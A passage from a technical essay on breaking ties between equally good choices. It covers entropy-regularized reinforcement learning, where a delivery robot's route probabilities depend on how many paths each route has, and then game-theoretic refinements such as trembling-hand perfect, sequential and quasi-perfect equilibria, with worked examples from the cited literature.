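Sequences of decisions bring a complication. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, consider problems in which actions have certain effects, every sequence ends, and there is no discounting. With an entropy bonus, the probability of a complete *trajectory* τ, meaning the whole sequence of states from start to finish, is then proportional to

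$$e^{\text{return}(\tau)/\beta},$$

where the return is the sum of its rewards. As β shrinks, the agent spreads its probability evenly over the optimal trajectories. An outcome that it can reach in two ways gets twice the weight of one that it can reach in only one way. Their example is a program that builds molecules from fragments and overproduces those it can assemble in more than one order.

The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose the ledge leads to a yard with four equally good doors, the hall and vase routes have one door each, and slips are not among the robot's options. All six successful trajectories earn 1, so they are equally likely at every β. Four of them use the ledge, so the robot takes it with probability 2/3. At the first decision, the ledge is worth 1 + β log 4, because choosing randomly among the four doors later earns an entropy bonus, while the other routes are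 worth 1 each. Softmax turns these values into weights of 4 for the ledge and 1 for each of the other routes.

If a programmer replaced the four doors with a single "enter the building" action, the ledge's share would fall to one third, although the building itself would be the same. The effect can be much larger in longer problems. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths leading to them, so the agent samples them far more often. For a language model, an answer with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the weight of an equally good answer with one.

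Under the same conditions, a reference penalty weights each trajectory by its reference probability times $e^{\text{return}/\beta}$. If the routes have equal returns and the reference policy takes the hall on 80% of trips, the ledge on 15% and the vase route on 5%, the robot keeps those proportions. If the reference policy instead copies couriers who took the ledge on 70% of trips, the robot will also take it on 70%.

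*Advantage Matching* describes the entropy bonus as a reference penalty with a uniform reference. This is right if the agent has the same number of options at every step, as a language model with a fixed vocabulary does, but the robot's number of options varies. A reference policy that chooses evenly among the three routes, and then evenly among any doors, gives the ledge a probability of one third, whereas the entropy bonus gives it two thirds.

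Discounting can make the imbalance more extreme. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in finite discounted problems the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest reference penalty, averaged over the states it visits. In the paper's three-state example, with a uniform reference and a discount rate of 0.9, the learned policy almost never took one of two equally good first actions, because randomness in later choices also lowers the penalty. If one action leads to a state where two choices remain optimal for ever, and the other to a state where only one does, the formula makes the first action $2^9$, or 512, times as likely as the second.

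Jhaveri and colleagues fix this by using a much weaker regulariser to calculate values than to choose actions. If the robot uses a strength of 0.01 for the values and 0.1 for the choice, the ledge is worth only 1 + 0.01 log 4, and the probability of choosing it falls from 2/3 to about 36%. As both strengths shrink, with the first shrinking faster, the probability approaches one third. Deleu and colleagues instead correct the reward for the number of ways to reach each outcome. This also gives one third if all four doors count as one outcome, but someone has to decide what counts as one outcome.

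### Does the reference penalty preserve variety in practice?

These limits assume that the agent can represent any policy and that training finds the optimum. Dymetman tested what happens when the first assumption fails. The model writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. But the model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot learn the rule in general. It can still reliably succeed by repeating one token three times.

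At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The reference proportions would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that the model now rarely produced. A weaker penalty made the model more accurate but moved it further from the limit that the formula predicts. Dymetman also found collapse at small β in a model that *could* represent the ideal policy, because gradient ascent did not reach it. The toy model has only 27 possible outputs, but the same mechanism can operate in any policy class where repeating one correct answer is easier than reproducing the right mixture.

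Results from real language models are mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the strength of the reference penalty for a model with half a billion parameters and found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. Their alternative stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds and trains on all of them equally. Averaged over three domains, it solved more problems than the reference penalty at the same level of variety. But the penalty did better in two of the three, where the reference model was already varied enough.

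Lochab and colleagues prefer to spread probability evenly over correct answers, first because the entropy bonus selects this policy. They state that it is the exact optimum for any sufficiently small bonus, but the softmax formula gives every wrong answer some probability at any positive β, so the claim holds only in the limit as β goes to 0. Their second argument is about robustness. If a later change rules out any $s$ of the $m$ correct answers, an even spread retains at least $(m-s)/m$ of its probability, and no other policy has a better worst case. A robot that divides its trips evenly among the three routes would still complete two thirds of them if any one route closed and it could not replan. But this argument leaves out differences in how likely the routes are to fail, and the ledge is more likely to fail than the hall.

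### Smoothness is not safety

With the entropy bonus and the four doors, the robot's policy changes smoothly with the reward. At β = 0.1, adding 0.01 to the reward for the hall lowers the probability of taking the ledge from 66.7% to 65.5%. A small error in the reward won't cause a sudden change of route, but the robot still travels beside a drop on about two thirds of its trips.

The smoothing also weakens deliberate corrections. Without regularisation, a bonus of 0.01 for the hall would keep the robot off the ledge entirely. At β = 0.1, the bonus must be about 0.6, more than half the value of the delivery, before the robot takes the ledge on fewer than 1% of trips. A designer who wants a small secondary reward to settle ties therefore needs β to be smaller than that reward, which brings back the sensitivity to small errors.

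Regularisation gives a unique policy, and a reference penalty can give a good one if the reference policy already avoids the ledge. But neither the entropy bonus nor the reference penalty depends on how many slips it takes to lose the parcel. The entropy bonus depends on how many ways there are to succeed, and the reference penalty depends on what some earlier policy did.

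## What does trembling-hand perfection demand, and is the demand justified?

Trembling-hand perfection breaks ties by keeping an equilibrium only if its strategies remain optimal when every player occasionally does something unintended. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this condition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) to repair subgame perfection, which he had proposed ten years earlier to exclude foolish plans in parts of a game that play never reaches. By 1975 Selten considered that earlier use of the word "perfect" premature, because difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained. For example, subgame perfection does not exclude the silly guess in Guess-the-Ace.

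### Two equivalent definitions

For a game in which each player chooses once, a *perturbed game* has the same payoffs, but each player $i$ must choose each action $s$ with at least a small positive probability $\eta_{i,s}$. These minimum probabilities, called *trembles*, can differ between players and between actions. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, or perfect equilibrium for short, is the limit $\sigma$ of a sequence of Nash equilibria $\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \dots$ of perturbed games whose trembles shrink to zero.

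*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) also gives a definition that doesn't use perturbed games. A strategy is *fully mixed* if it gives every action positive probability. The strategies $\sigma$ form a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of fully mixed strategies $\sigma^k$ converges to $\sigma$, and each player's $\sigma_i$ is a best response to the other players' strategies in every $\sigma^k$.

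Suppose $\sigma_i$ uses an action $s$ with positive probability. The perturbed equilibria $\sigma^k$ approach $\sigma$ while the minimum probability required for $s$ shrinks to zero, so they eventually give $s$ more than its minimum. In equilibrium, a player does that only if $s$ is a best response. Therefore, once $k$ is large enough, every action that $\sigma_i$ uses is a best response to the others' strategies in $\sigma^k$, and so is $\sigma_i$ itself.

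For the converse, we start with the fully mixed sequence and build the perturbed games around it. For each action that $\sigma_i$ leaves unused, we set the minimum equal to the probability that $\sigma_i^k$ gives it, which shrinks to zero. For each action that $\sigma_i$ uses, we choose a minimum that is below the probability $\sigma_i^k$ gives it and also shrinks to zero. The strategies in $\sigma^k$ then give unused actions only the minimum and put all remaining probability on best responses, so they are an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

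Suppose two robots have to carry a heavy parcel together, and each chooses a door without seeing the other's choice. If both go to the front door, they deliver the parcel and earn 1 each. The back door is locked, so both earn 0 if either robot goes there.

| | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|
| **Front** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both robots going to the front is an equilibrium. Both going to the back is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switches to the front alone still earns 0.

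If each robot must choose each door with probability at least ε, the second robot goes to the front with probability at least ε. The first robot then earns at least ε on average at the front and 0 at the back, so it should go to the front as often as it can, with probability 1 − ε. The same holds for the second robot. These strategies form the only equilibrium of the perturbed game, and as ε shrinks to zero they approach the equilibrium at the front door. Unequal trembles give the same result, because the front is the better choice whenever the partner goes there with probability above zero.

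Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium by the fixed-point argument that John Nash used for ordinary games. The strategies lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges as the trembles shrink to zero, and its limit is perfect by definition. The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because any deviation that was profitable there would also be profitable in perturbed games close enough to the limit.

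### The link with weak dominance

Going to the back door is weakly dominated, and no perfect equilibrium of a game in table form uses a weakly dominated strategy. Fully mixed opponents play every combination of actions with positive probability, including those against which the dominating strategy does better, so it is strictly better on average. In Guess-the-Ace, the sensible guess becomes strictly better as soon as Player 1 has any chance of making the offer by mistake. (The guarantee can fail when trembles apply separately to each move in a game tree, as Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out.)

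With two players, the converse is also true, and an equilibrium in undominated strategies is perfect. The proof uses a result that Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, credit to David Pearce. A strategy is undominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of the opponents' actions positive probability. When there is only one opponent, such a belief is just a fully mixed strategy, say $\tau$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is a best response to $\tau$ and also to the opponent's equilibrium strategy $\sigma_2$. Because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, it is then a best response to

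$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_2 + \varepsilon\,\tau$$

for every ε between 0 and 1. Repeating this for Player 2 gives the sequence that the definition requires. If the equilibrium strategy is a mixture, the whole mixture has to be undominated, which can fail even when each action in it is undominated.

With three players, perfection demands more. Kajii and Morris illustrate this with a game in which Players 2 and 3 each have a correct action that earns 1 and a mistaken one that earns 0, whatever anyone else does. Player 1 chooses between A and B, with these payoffs:

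| What the others do | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one makes a mistake | 1 | 0 |
| Both make a mistake | 0 | 1 |

B belongs to an equilibrium and is undominated, since it is better when both of the other players slip. But if each of them slips independently 1% of the time, exactly one slips in 1.98% of games and both slip in 0.01%, so A is better. For slip rates $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$, A's advantage is $\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3 - 3\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3$, which is positive whenever both rates are small. The equilibrium with B is therefore not perfect.

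The result depends on the slips being independent. If most mistakes came from a power cut that affected both players, double mistakes could be more common than single ones, and B would be the better choice. Kajii and Morris remark that work on refinements has concentrated on independent doubts "for no obvious reason".

The extra demand also makes perfection harder to check. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard with three players, even if all three always receive the same payoff. So no known method can do this check quickly for all large games.

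### Who chooses the trembles?

With the two doors, all trembles lead to the same equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which the choice of trembles matters:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 should always choose Top, and Player 2 then earns 0 from either Left or Right. If Player 1 slips to Middle with probability 0.002 and to Bottom with probability 0.001, Left earns Player 2 twice as much as Right, and swapping the two probabilities reverses this. The definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, so Left and Right both belong to perfect equilibria. With equal trembles, so does any mixture of the two. Player 2's choice matters to Player 1, who earns 2 or 1 depending on it.

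Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on the order of deletion. Left dominates Right if Bottom is deleted first, but Right dominates Left if Middle is deleted first. Hillas and Kohlberg attribute the conflict to two incompatible ways of treating actions that nobody expects. The rule against weakly dominated strategies uses those actions to break ties, while repeated deletion treats some of them as irrelevant.

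An obvious response is to require robustness to all trembles, as Akira Okada did in 1981 with *strict perfection*. An equilibrium is strictly perfect if, for every sequence of trembles shrinking to zero, some equilibria of the perturbed games converge to it. No equilibrium of the game above is strictly perfect, because any in which Player 2 sometimes chooses Right fails when slips to Middle are more likely than slips to Bottom, and any in which Player 2 sometimes chooses Left fails when slips to Bottom are more likely.

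Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens therefore applied the requirement to sets of equilibria in 1986. Their *stable set* is a minimal closed set such that every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member. In this game, (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) form a stable set, since any small enough trembles leave an equilibrium close to one or the other. But Govindan and Wilson note that such sets can leave out every equilibrium found by backward induction. Mertens later strengthened the definition, which among other things made the sets connected, so the set in this game must also include all the mixtures of Left and Right.

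A stable set tells an analyst which predictions are robust. An agent playing as Player 2 still has to choose between Left and Right.

### Doubts about payoffs

A model of a game can also have slightly wrong payoffs. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) argue that an analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if the grounds for rejecting it disappear in games arbitrarily close to the model. They call an equilibrium *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best response, apart from strategies that always lead to the same payoffs. Strict equilibria pass all the standard tests. Fudenberg and colleagues then ask which equilibria are limits of strict equilibria in nearby games.

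For a game in table form, every equilibrium without randomisation is such a limit, because adding a small amount to each player's payoff at the equilibrium outcome makes the equilibrium strict. Fudenberg and colleagues use the payoffs of the two-door game as an example. If meeting at the back door earns each robot 0.01 instead of 0, meeting there becomes a strict equilibrium. If a robot's partner intends to go to the back but slips to the front with probability $t$, the robot earns on average $t$ at the front and $0.01(1-t)$ at the back, so the back is better whenever $t$ is below about 0.0099. Whether the analyst should reject the back door therefore depends on how large the possible error in the payoffs is compared with the chance of a slip.

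The equilibrium at the back door is still less robust than the one at the front. A bonus of 0.01 for choosing the front, whatever the partner does, eliminates the equilibrium at the back, while the equilibrium at the front survives every sufficiently small change in payoffs. So the argument shows only that the analyst cannot be sure of rejecting the back door.

In game trees, the result depends on what players might know about one another. Suppose that in one in a million games of Guess-the-Ace, a sponsor rewards Player 1 for making the offer and pays Player 2 100,000 dollars for correctly naming the ace of spades. Only Player 1 knows when this happens. An ordinary Player 1 never makes the offer, so Player 2 can infer from an offer that the sponsor is involved. Naming the ace of spades then earns about 1,900 dollars on average, roughly twice as much as the other guess. Fudenberg and colleagues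 prove that, if such doubts are allowed, every equilibrium without randomisation is a limit of strict equilibria.

The sponsor example works because Player 1 knows more about Player 2's payoffs than Player 2 does. If each player knows their own payoffs and has no special information about anyone else's, an unexpected move shows only that the player who made it has unusual payoffs, so the silly guess is still unreasonable. The equilibria that survive then correspond closely to a version of trembling-hand perfection in the table form of the game. If the players' private information may be correlated, the trembles may be correlated too, which would allow action B again in the three-player game.

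Another complaint, made by David Kreps and others, is that trembles have no explanation. Kajii and Morris use similar doubts to answer it. In their model, ordinary players never slip, but each player has a small chance of being *committed*, meaning that one action is best for them whatever the others do. Kajii and Morris consider sequences of such games in which each player could be committed to any of their actions, commitments are independent across players, and the probability of commitment shrinks to zero. They show that an equilibrium is perfect exactly when it is the limit of equilibria for some such sequence. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe use their random payoff shocks similarly, and keep an equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria as the shocks vanish.

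Requiring an equilibrium to survive every such doubt would be too demanding. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, adapted from Ariel Rubinstein, two players earn 1 each if both choose A, a player who chooses A alone loses 2, and a player who chooses B earns 0. Both choosing A is a strict equilibrium, so it survives small trembles. But a player prefers B if the other player's probability of choosing B is more than one third.

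The players exchange messages that sometimes get lost, so neither is sure how many the other has received. After one very unlikely number of messages, Player 1 is committed to B. If Player 2 has received nearly that many, they think it more than one third likely that Player 1 is committed, so they choose B. Player 1 then also chooses B after the next number of messages, and the same reasoning repeats until every ordinary player chooses B.

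### Do evolution and learning remove dominated strategies?

*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* recounts that Nash suggested an interpretation of equilibrium that requires little rationality. Members of large populations play a game repeatedly, without necessarily understanding its structure, and experience leads them towards an equilibrium. On this interpretation, one might expect weakly dominated strategies to die out.

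The missed-chance game, where only going down profits from Player 2's mistake, shows why they may not. Let $d$ be the share of Player 1s who go down and $m$ the share of Player 2s who make the mistake. In the *replicator dynamic*, a standard model of evolution, an action spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population's average payoff:

$$\dot d = d(1-d)\,m, \qquad \dot m = -m(1-m)\,d.$$

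These equations keep the product $(1-d)(1-m)$ constant. If half of the Player 1s go down at first and 10% of the Player 2s make the mistake, the product is 0.45, so 45% of the Player 1s still go up after the mistakes die out. Going up survives because it loses only when opponents make mistakes, and opponents stop making them before it disappears.

Continual random mistakes need not solve the problem. Suppose members of both populations abandon their action at the same small rate and pick a new one at random. Mistakes by Player 2 then persist, but the disadvantage of going up is only about as large as the rate at which random switching brings Player 1s back to it. As the rate shrinks to zero, the share of Player 1s going up approaches one third. But in Selten's perturbed game, Player 1 responds fully to even the slightest advantage and goes up with only the minimum required probability.

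Evolution does remove the dominated action in some games. In the two-door game, the same replicator dynamic leads both populations to the front door from any starting point where both doors are in use, because the front door becomes more rewarding for robots as more of their partners choose it.

Learning algorithms can also miss perfect equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues study *potential games*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone deviates. In some of these games, perfect equilibria are arbitrarily more efficient than the equilibria that gradient descent typically reaches, but in others perfect equilibria can be very inefficient too. For potential games made up of separate two-player interactions, the researchers show how a form of gradient descent with built-in trembles can find refined equilibria. Programmers can add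 trembles deliberately, but that is not evidence that people or populations behave as if they had them.

### Replacing trembles with axioms

Kohlberg and Mertens hoped to derive refinements from principles of rational choice, so that nobody would have to decide which mistakes to assume. Govindan and Wilson's 2025 paper completes a version of this programme for games with any finite number of players. They consider rules that select one or more closed, connected sets of Nash equilibria in every finite game, and impose three axioms:

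- **Backward induction.** Each selected set must contain a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium. This is a refinement for game trees in which players guard against other people's mistakes but not their own future ones.
- **Irrelevant strategies.** Adding weakly dominated strategies that are strategically irrelevant must not change the selection.
- **Irrelevant players.** Adding players whose strategies are irrelevant to the original players must not change it either.

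The last two axioms rule out *framing effects*, in which the presentation of a problem changes how people respond to it. Irrelevance needs a careful definition, because adding an ordinary dominated strategy can change which equilibria are perfect.

Govindan and Wilson prove that, for game trees with generic payoffs and players who forget nothing, any rule satisfying the three axioms selects only outcomes of stable sets in Mertens's sense. Mertens's stability also satisfies the axioms. Together the axioms imply robustness to trembles, though none of them has to mention mistakes, because quasi-perfection can be defined equivalently using ranked beliefs.

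This is a good answer to the complaint that trembles are arbitrary, but the choice of axioms still determines which perturbations matter. Strengthening Govindan and Wilson's two irrelevance axioms changes the result from stability to *essentiality*, which requires robustness to changes in payoffs as well as to trembles. Someone who doubts the payoffs more than the players' ability to carry out their strategies might prefer the stronger version.

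The theorem also concerns only outcomes. A game may have several stable outcomes, and an agent that has chosen one still needs a plan for off-path situations.

### Predicting players or designing an agent

How much the objections matter depends on the purpose of assuming trembles. All of them apply if the purpose is to predict what fallible players will do. Real mistakes have patterns and common causes, and the definition specifies neither. An economist who predicts Left in Hillas and Kohlberg's game needs evidence that Player 1 slips to Middle more often than to Bottom. The prediction also assumes that players respond to tiny risks, but the evolving populations described above did not do so reliably.

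Hillas and Kohlberg reject the idea that a theory of rational play has to include mistakes. Their definition of rationality gives a similar result by slightly varying the player's beliefs instead. A choice is *admissibly rational* for a given belief if it is also optimal for every belief in some sequence that converges to the given one, where each belief in the sequence rules nothing out.

A designer can use trembles more modestly, to choose which equilibrium a program plays. Ganzfried starts from the fact that the program has to play some equilibrium. The designer need not claim that opponents slip at vanishing rates, and the evolutionary objection doesn't apply because the designer can remove a dominated strategy directly. Removing such strategies is the safest use of perfection. If the payoffs are right, replacing a weakly dominated strategy with one that dominates it never lowers the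 program's payoff, whatever the opponents do and however their mistakes are related.

The designer has to choose the trembles, and a bad choice can make the agent prepare for the wrong mistakes. Ganzfried also argues that one irrational move by an opponent is a poor reason to assume that all players take every action with positive probability.

Errors in the payoffs remain a problem for the designer too, though the resulting losses can be unequal. If meeting at the back door is worth 0.01 and the designer doesn't know it, a robot loses 0.01 by going to the front when its partner goes to the back, but loses 1 by going to the back when its partner goes to the front.

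The definition so far does not break the delivery robot's tie between the ledge, the hall and the vase route. The robot acts alone, so it has no opponents whose mistakes it could guard against. If a tremble means occasionally choosing a different route and then following it correctly, every route still earns 1, and all three remain perfect.

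## In a sequence of decisions, whose mistakes should count?

The delivery robot slips on the way, after it has chosen a route, so we have to treat a trip as a sequence of decisions. When the robot makes the first decision, it has to assume something about the mistakes that could follow, and game theorists disagree about whether those should include its own.

### Beliefs about situations that should never arise

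Hidden information can leave a game tree with no self-contained parts for subgame perfection to test, as in Guess-the-Ace. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) shows that a little hidden information is enough. In the paper's first game, Black can end play at once and win 1 from White. If Black continues, White chooses between left, which wins nothing, and right, which wins 5 from Black. White's plan to go left is part of a Nash equilibrium, but subgame perfection excludes it.

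Now Black has a second way to continue, which White cannot tell apart from the first. After this second move, left wins White 1 and right again wins 5. White should still go right, whichever move Black made. But White's decision now covers two points of the tree, so no self-contained part of the game begins there, and the plan of going left passes the test.

Drawing the game differently sometimes lets subgame perfection apply to more decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses diagrams that show which variables influence which. In one of its examples, a firm decides whether to hire a worker, knowing whether the worker went to university but not whether the worker is lazy. The game tree has no self-contained part smaller than the whole. But if laziness doesn't affect the firm's profit, the diagram shows that the firm can settle its decision separately,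 so subgame perfection applies to it. This doesn't help when the hidden fact matters, as the top card does in Guess-the-Ace.

A more general remedy is to specify what players believe as well as what they do. In a *sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria*, each player has a belief at every information set, including the off-path ones, about which point of the tree play has reached. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given that belief. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning that some sequence of fully mixed strategies $\sigma^k$ converges to the equilibrium strategies and produces them in the limit. For a point $x$ in an information set $I$, the belief is

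$$\mu(x) = \lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{P^{\sigma^k}(x)}{P^{\sigma^k}(I)},$$

where $P^{\sigma^k}$ is the probability of getting there under $\sigma^k$. For situations that arise in equilibrium, this is just Bayes' rule. For the others, Bayes' rule alone would mean dividing zero by zero.

In Guess-the-Ace, Player 1 makes the offer without having seen the card, so the chance that the top card is the ace of spades is still one in 52, however often Player 1 makes the offer by mistake. Player 2 therefore has to make the sensible guess. Without consistency, Player 2 could defend the silly guess by believing that the ace was on top.

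Kreps and Wilson claimed that a consistent belief about an unexpected situation could always be explained by some other set of strategies that would lead to that situation. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that some consistent beliefs cannot be explained this way.

Sequential equilibrium can exclude foolish plans that a ban on weakly dominated strategies would allow. Farina describes a version of Guess-the-Ace in which Player 1 may pay the 1,000 dollars even after a wrong guess. The silly guess is no longer dominated, because it would be the better guess if Player 1 paid after that wrong guess and no other. But a sensible Player 1 wouldn't pay 1,000 dollars for nothing, so in a sequential equilibrium Player 2 can't expect that payment.

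The reverse can happen too, as a game between two warehouse robots in Hammond and colleagues shows. The first robot fulfils orders, quickly or slowly. The second sees this and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair breakages but may obstruct the first. The first robot's average payoffs are:

| | Second robot patrols | Second robot stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 2 | 4 |
| **Slow** | 1 | 2 |

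The second robot's best reply is to patrol only if the first moves quickly. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, so each speed is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. These are also sequential equilibria, because the second robot sees the first one's choice and has no uncertainty about it. But if the second robot picks the wrong reply with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, moving quickly earns 2 + 2ε and moving slowly earns 2 − ε′. Moving quickly is therefore better for any positive error rates, however small.

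Sequential equilibrium misses this because it uses mistakes only to form beliefs. Given those beliefs, a player's choice has to be optimal only in the limit, where the mistakes have disappeared.

### Counting your own future slips

Selten's definition for game trees does make players respond to the mistakes. An *extensive-form perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games, as for games in table form, but now every action at every information set has a minimum probability. It is as if a separate agent made each decision, with all of a player's agents sharing that player's payoff. Each agent takes into account the possible mistakes of all the others, including those that will later act for the same player.

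Eric van Damme changed this last feature in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games* (1984). In his *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players guard against other people's mistakes but assume that they will make no further mistakes themselves.

Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, compares the definitions of extensive-form perfection and quasi-perfection. Both use a sequence of fully mixed strategies $b^t$ that converges to the equilibrium strategies $b$, and both require that what $b$ prescribes at each information set be optimal when the other players follow $b^t$. Under extensive-form perfection, the player's own decisions elsewhere also follow $b^t$, slips included, whereas under quasi-perfection they follow $b$. A quasi-perfect player still needs a good plan for situations that only their own earlier slip could have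 led to.

The smallest example of the difference has one decision-maker. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, adapts it from Kohlberg and Mertens. The player can stop and take 1, or move on and then choose between 1 and 0. The opponent pays whatever the player wins and has no decisions. If the player moves on with probability $p$, and then takes the 0 with probability $q$, the expected payoff is

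$$(1-p) + p(1-q) = 1 - pq.$$

Suppose each action must have probability at least ε. Then $q$ is at least ε, so moving on is worth at most 1 − ε, while stopping is worth exactly 1. The player therefore moves on with probability ε, and always stops in the limit as ε goes to 0. Under quasi-perfection, the player ignores $q$ when choosing $p$, so stopping and moving on are both worth 1 and any $p$ is acceptable. Both definitions require the player to take the 1 at the second decision.

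Farina sets out the constraints that programs use to find these equilibria, and they show the same contrast. For extensive-form perfection, the probability of moving on *and* taking the 0 must be at least ε times the probability of moving on, so moving on more often forces more mistakes. For quasi-perfection, a sufficient recipe from Miltersen and Sørensen sets the minimum for the whole sequence of moves, at ε for a sequence of one move, ε² for two, and so on. The player must then take the 0 with total probability at least ε², however often they move on. Their best payoff is 1 − ε² either way, so they gain nothing by stopping.

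Farina and Sandholm show that this recipe can produce absurd play if it uses the same minimum, ε, for every sequence, even though that minimum still forces the players to visit the whole tree. In their example, Player 1 can end the game and win 2, or give Player 2 the move. Player 2 can accept a result of 0, or hand the move back, after which Player 1 chooses between winning 1 and losing 2. Player 1 would choose to win 1, so Player 2 should accept 0.

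With the uniform minimum, Player 1 must plan to reach "win 1" and "lose 2" with probability at least ε each, and so must give up the move with probability at least 2ε. Giving up the move is a mistake, so Player 1 does it with probability exactly 2ε, split evenly between the two outcomes. After giving up the move, Player 1 therefore plans to choose the loss half the time, and Player 2 responds by handing the move back. This split remains as ε shrinks, so the limit is not even subgame perfect. With minimums of ε and ε², the loss would need only a share ε²/ε = ε of the continuation, and that share vanishes as ε shrinks.

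### Should an agent trust itself more than others?

Hillas offers two interpretations of a tremble. In the first, players really make mistakes, so a theory that ignored a player's own mistakes would be incomplete. In the second, a tremble represents a player's slight doubt about what others will do. Players have no such doubt about their own plans, so quasi-perfection is the natural definition under this interpretation.

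The best-known argument for quasi-perfection comes from Jean-François Mertens and concerns weak dominance. Blume and Meier illustrate it with a game in which the first player can do a simple task or hand it to the second. Both players earn 1 if the task is done correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first player slips with probability 0.002 and the second with probability 0.001. Handing the task over then succeeds 99.9% of the time, and keeping it succeeds 99.8% of the time. If both error rates shrink in proportion, handing it over remains slightly better, so doing so is part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Yet handing it over is weakly dominated, because keeping the task and doing it correctly earns 1 for certain.

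This game also has an extensive-form perfect equilibrium in which the first player keeps the task. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) describes a game in which *every* extensive-form perfect equilibrium involves a dominated strategy. Two players vote in secret on which of them will do a task. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If both vote for themselves, a random draw picks one of them, who doesn't learn that there was a draw. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never fails does the task.

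Let the players' slip rates at the task be $e_1$ and $e_2$. If Player 2 votes for Player 2, then Player 1 compares

$$1 - \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \quad\text{(voting for Player 1)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad 1 - e_2 \quad\text{(voting for Player 2)}.$$

Player 1 does better by voting for themselves only if $e_1 < e_2$, and Player 2 only if $e_2 < e_1$. Both can't be true, so at least one of them votes for the other player. But a player who is sure of doing the task correctly never loses by voting for themselves, and gains if the other player also votes for themselves and might make a mistake. In the only quasi-perfect outcome, therefore, both players vote for themselves. Since quasi-perfect equilibria are always sequential and never use weakly dominated strategies, Mertens judged the concept "far superior" to the original, despite its name. Farina and Sandholm describe this as the consensus in the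 literature.

I find the argument convincing for players who are reliable but unsure of each other, and weaker for players who make mistakes themselves. "Keep the task and do it correctly" dominates handing it over only if the player can choose to do it correctly. A player who really slips twice as often as a partner should hand the task over, because the plan that supposedly dominates this choice is one the player can't be sure of carrying out.

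Blume and Meier accept Mertens's objection but find it odd that quasi-perfection lets an agent continue in the stop-or-continue game, risking a mistake, when the agent could secure the 1 immediately. In their solution, *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, a player takes their own future mistakes into account but treats them as infinitely less likely than those of the other players combined. The definition uses two sets of trembles, η for the other players and ξ for the player's own mistakes. The analyst first shrinks ξ to zero while holding η fixed, then shrinks η.

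In the stop-or-continue game, the player stops because moving on would slightly lower their payoff through ξ. In the task game, the first player keeps the task because the risk of keeping it, ξ, is far smaller than the risk of handing it over, η. Blume and Meier prove that every finite game in which players forget nothing has such an equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium is quasi-perfect.

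The drawback is that each player regards their own slips as negligible compared with the other's, which cannot be true of both. This assumption may suit a theory of doubt about other people, but it is strange for machines whose error rates an engineer could measure. In some games, including the voting game, no equilibrium is both extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect, so no definition can fully satisfy both standards.

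These disputes depend on exact ties. Blume and Meier cite results showing that for generic payoffs in any game tree, the sequential, extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same. If the payoff from stopping were 1.01 instead of 1, the player would stop under all three definitions, and if it were 0.99, the player would move on. The robot's three routes tie exactly, so the choice of definition matters there.

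### When only the opponent errs

A poker program doesn't click the wrong button, so its designer may care only about human mistakes. Farina and Sandholm's *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium* assigns trembles to only one player, the "imperfect" one. That player's strategy must meet the conditions for quasi-perfection, including trembles, and the machine plays a best response to that strategy. This also makes the equilibrium easier to compute.

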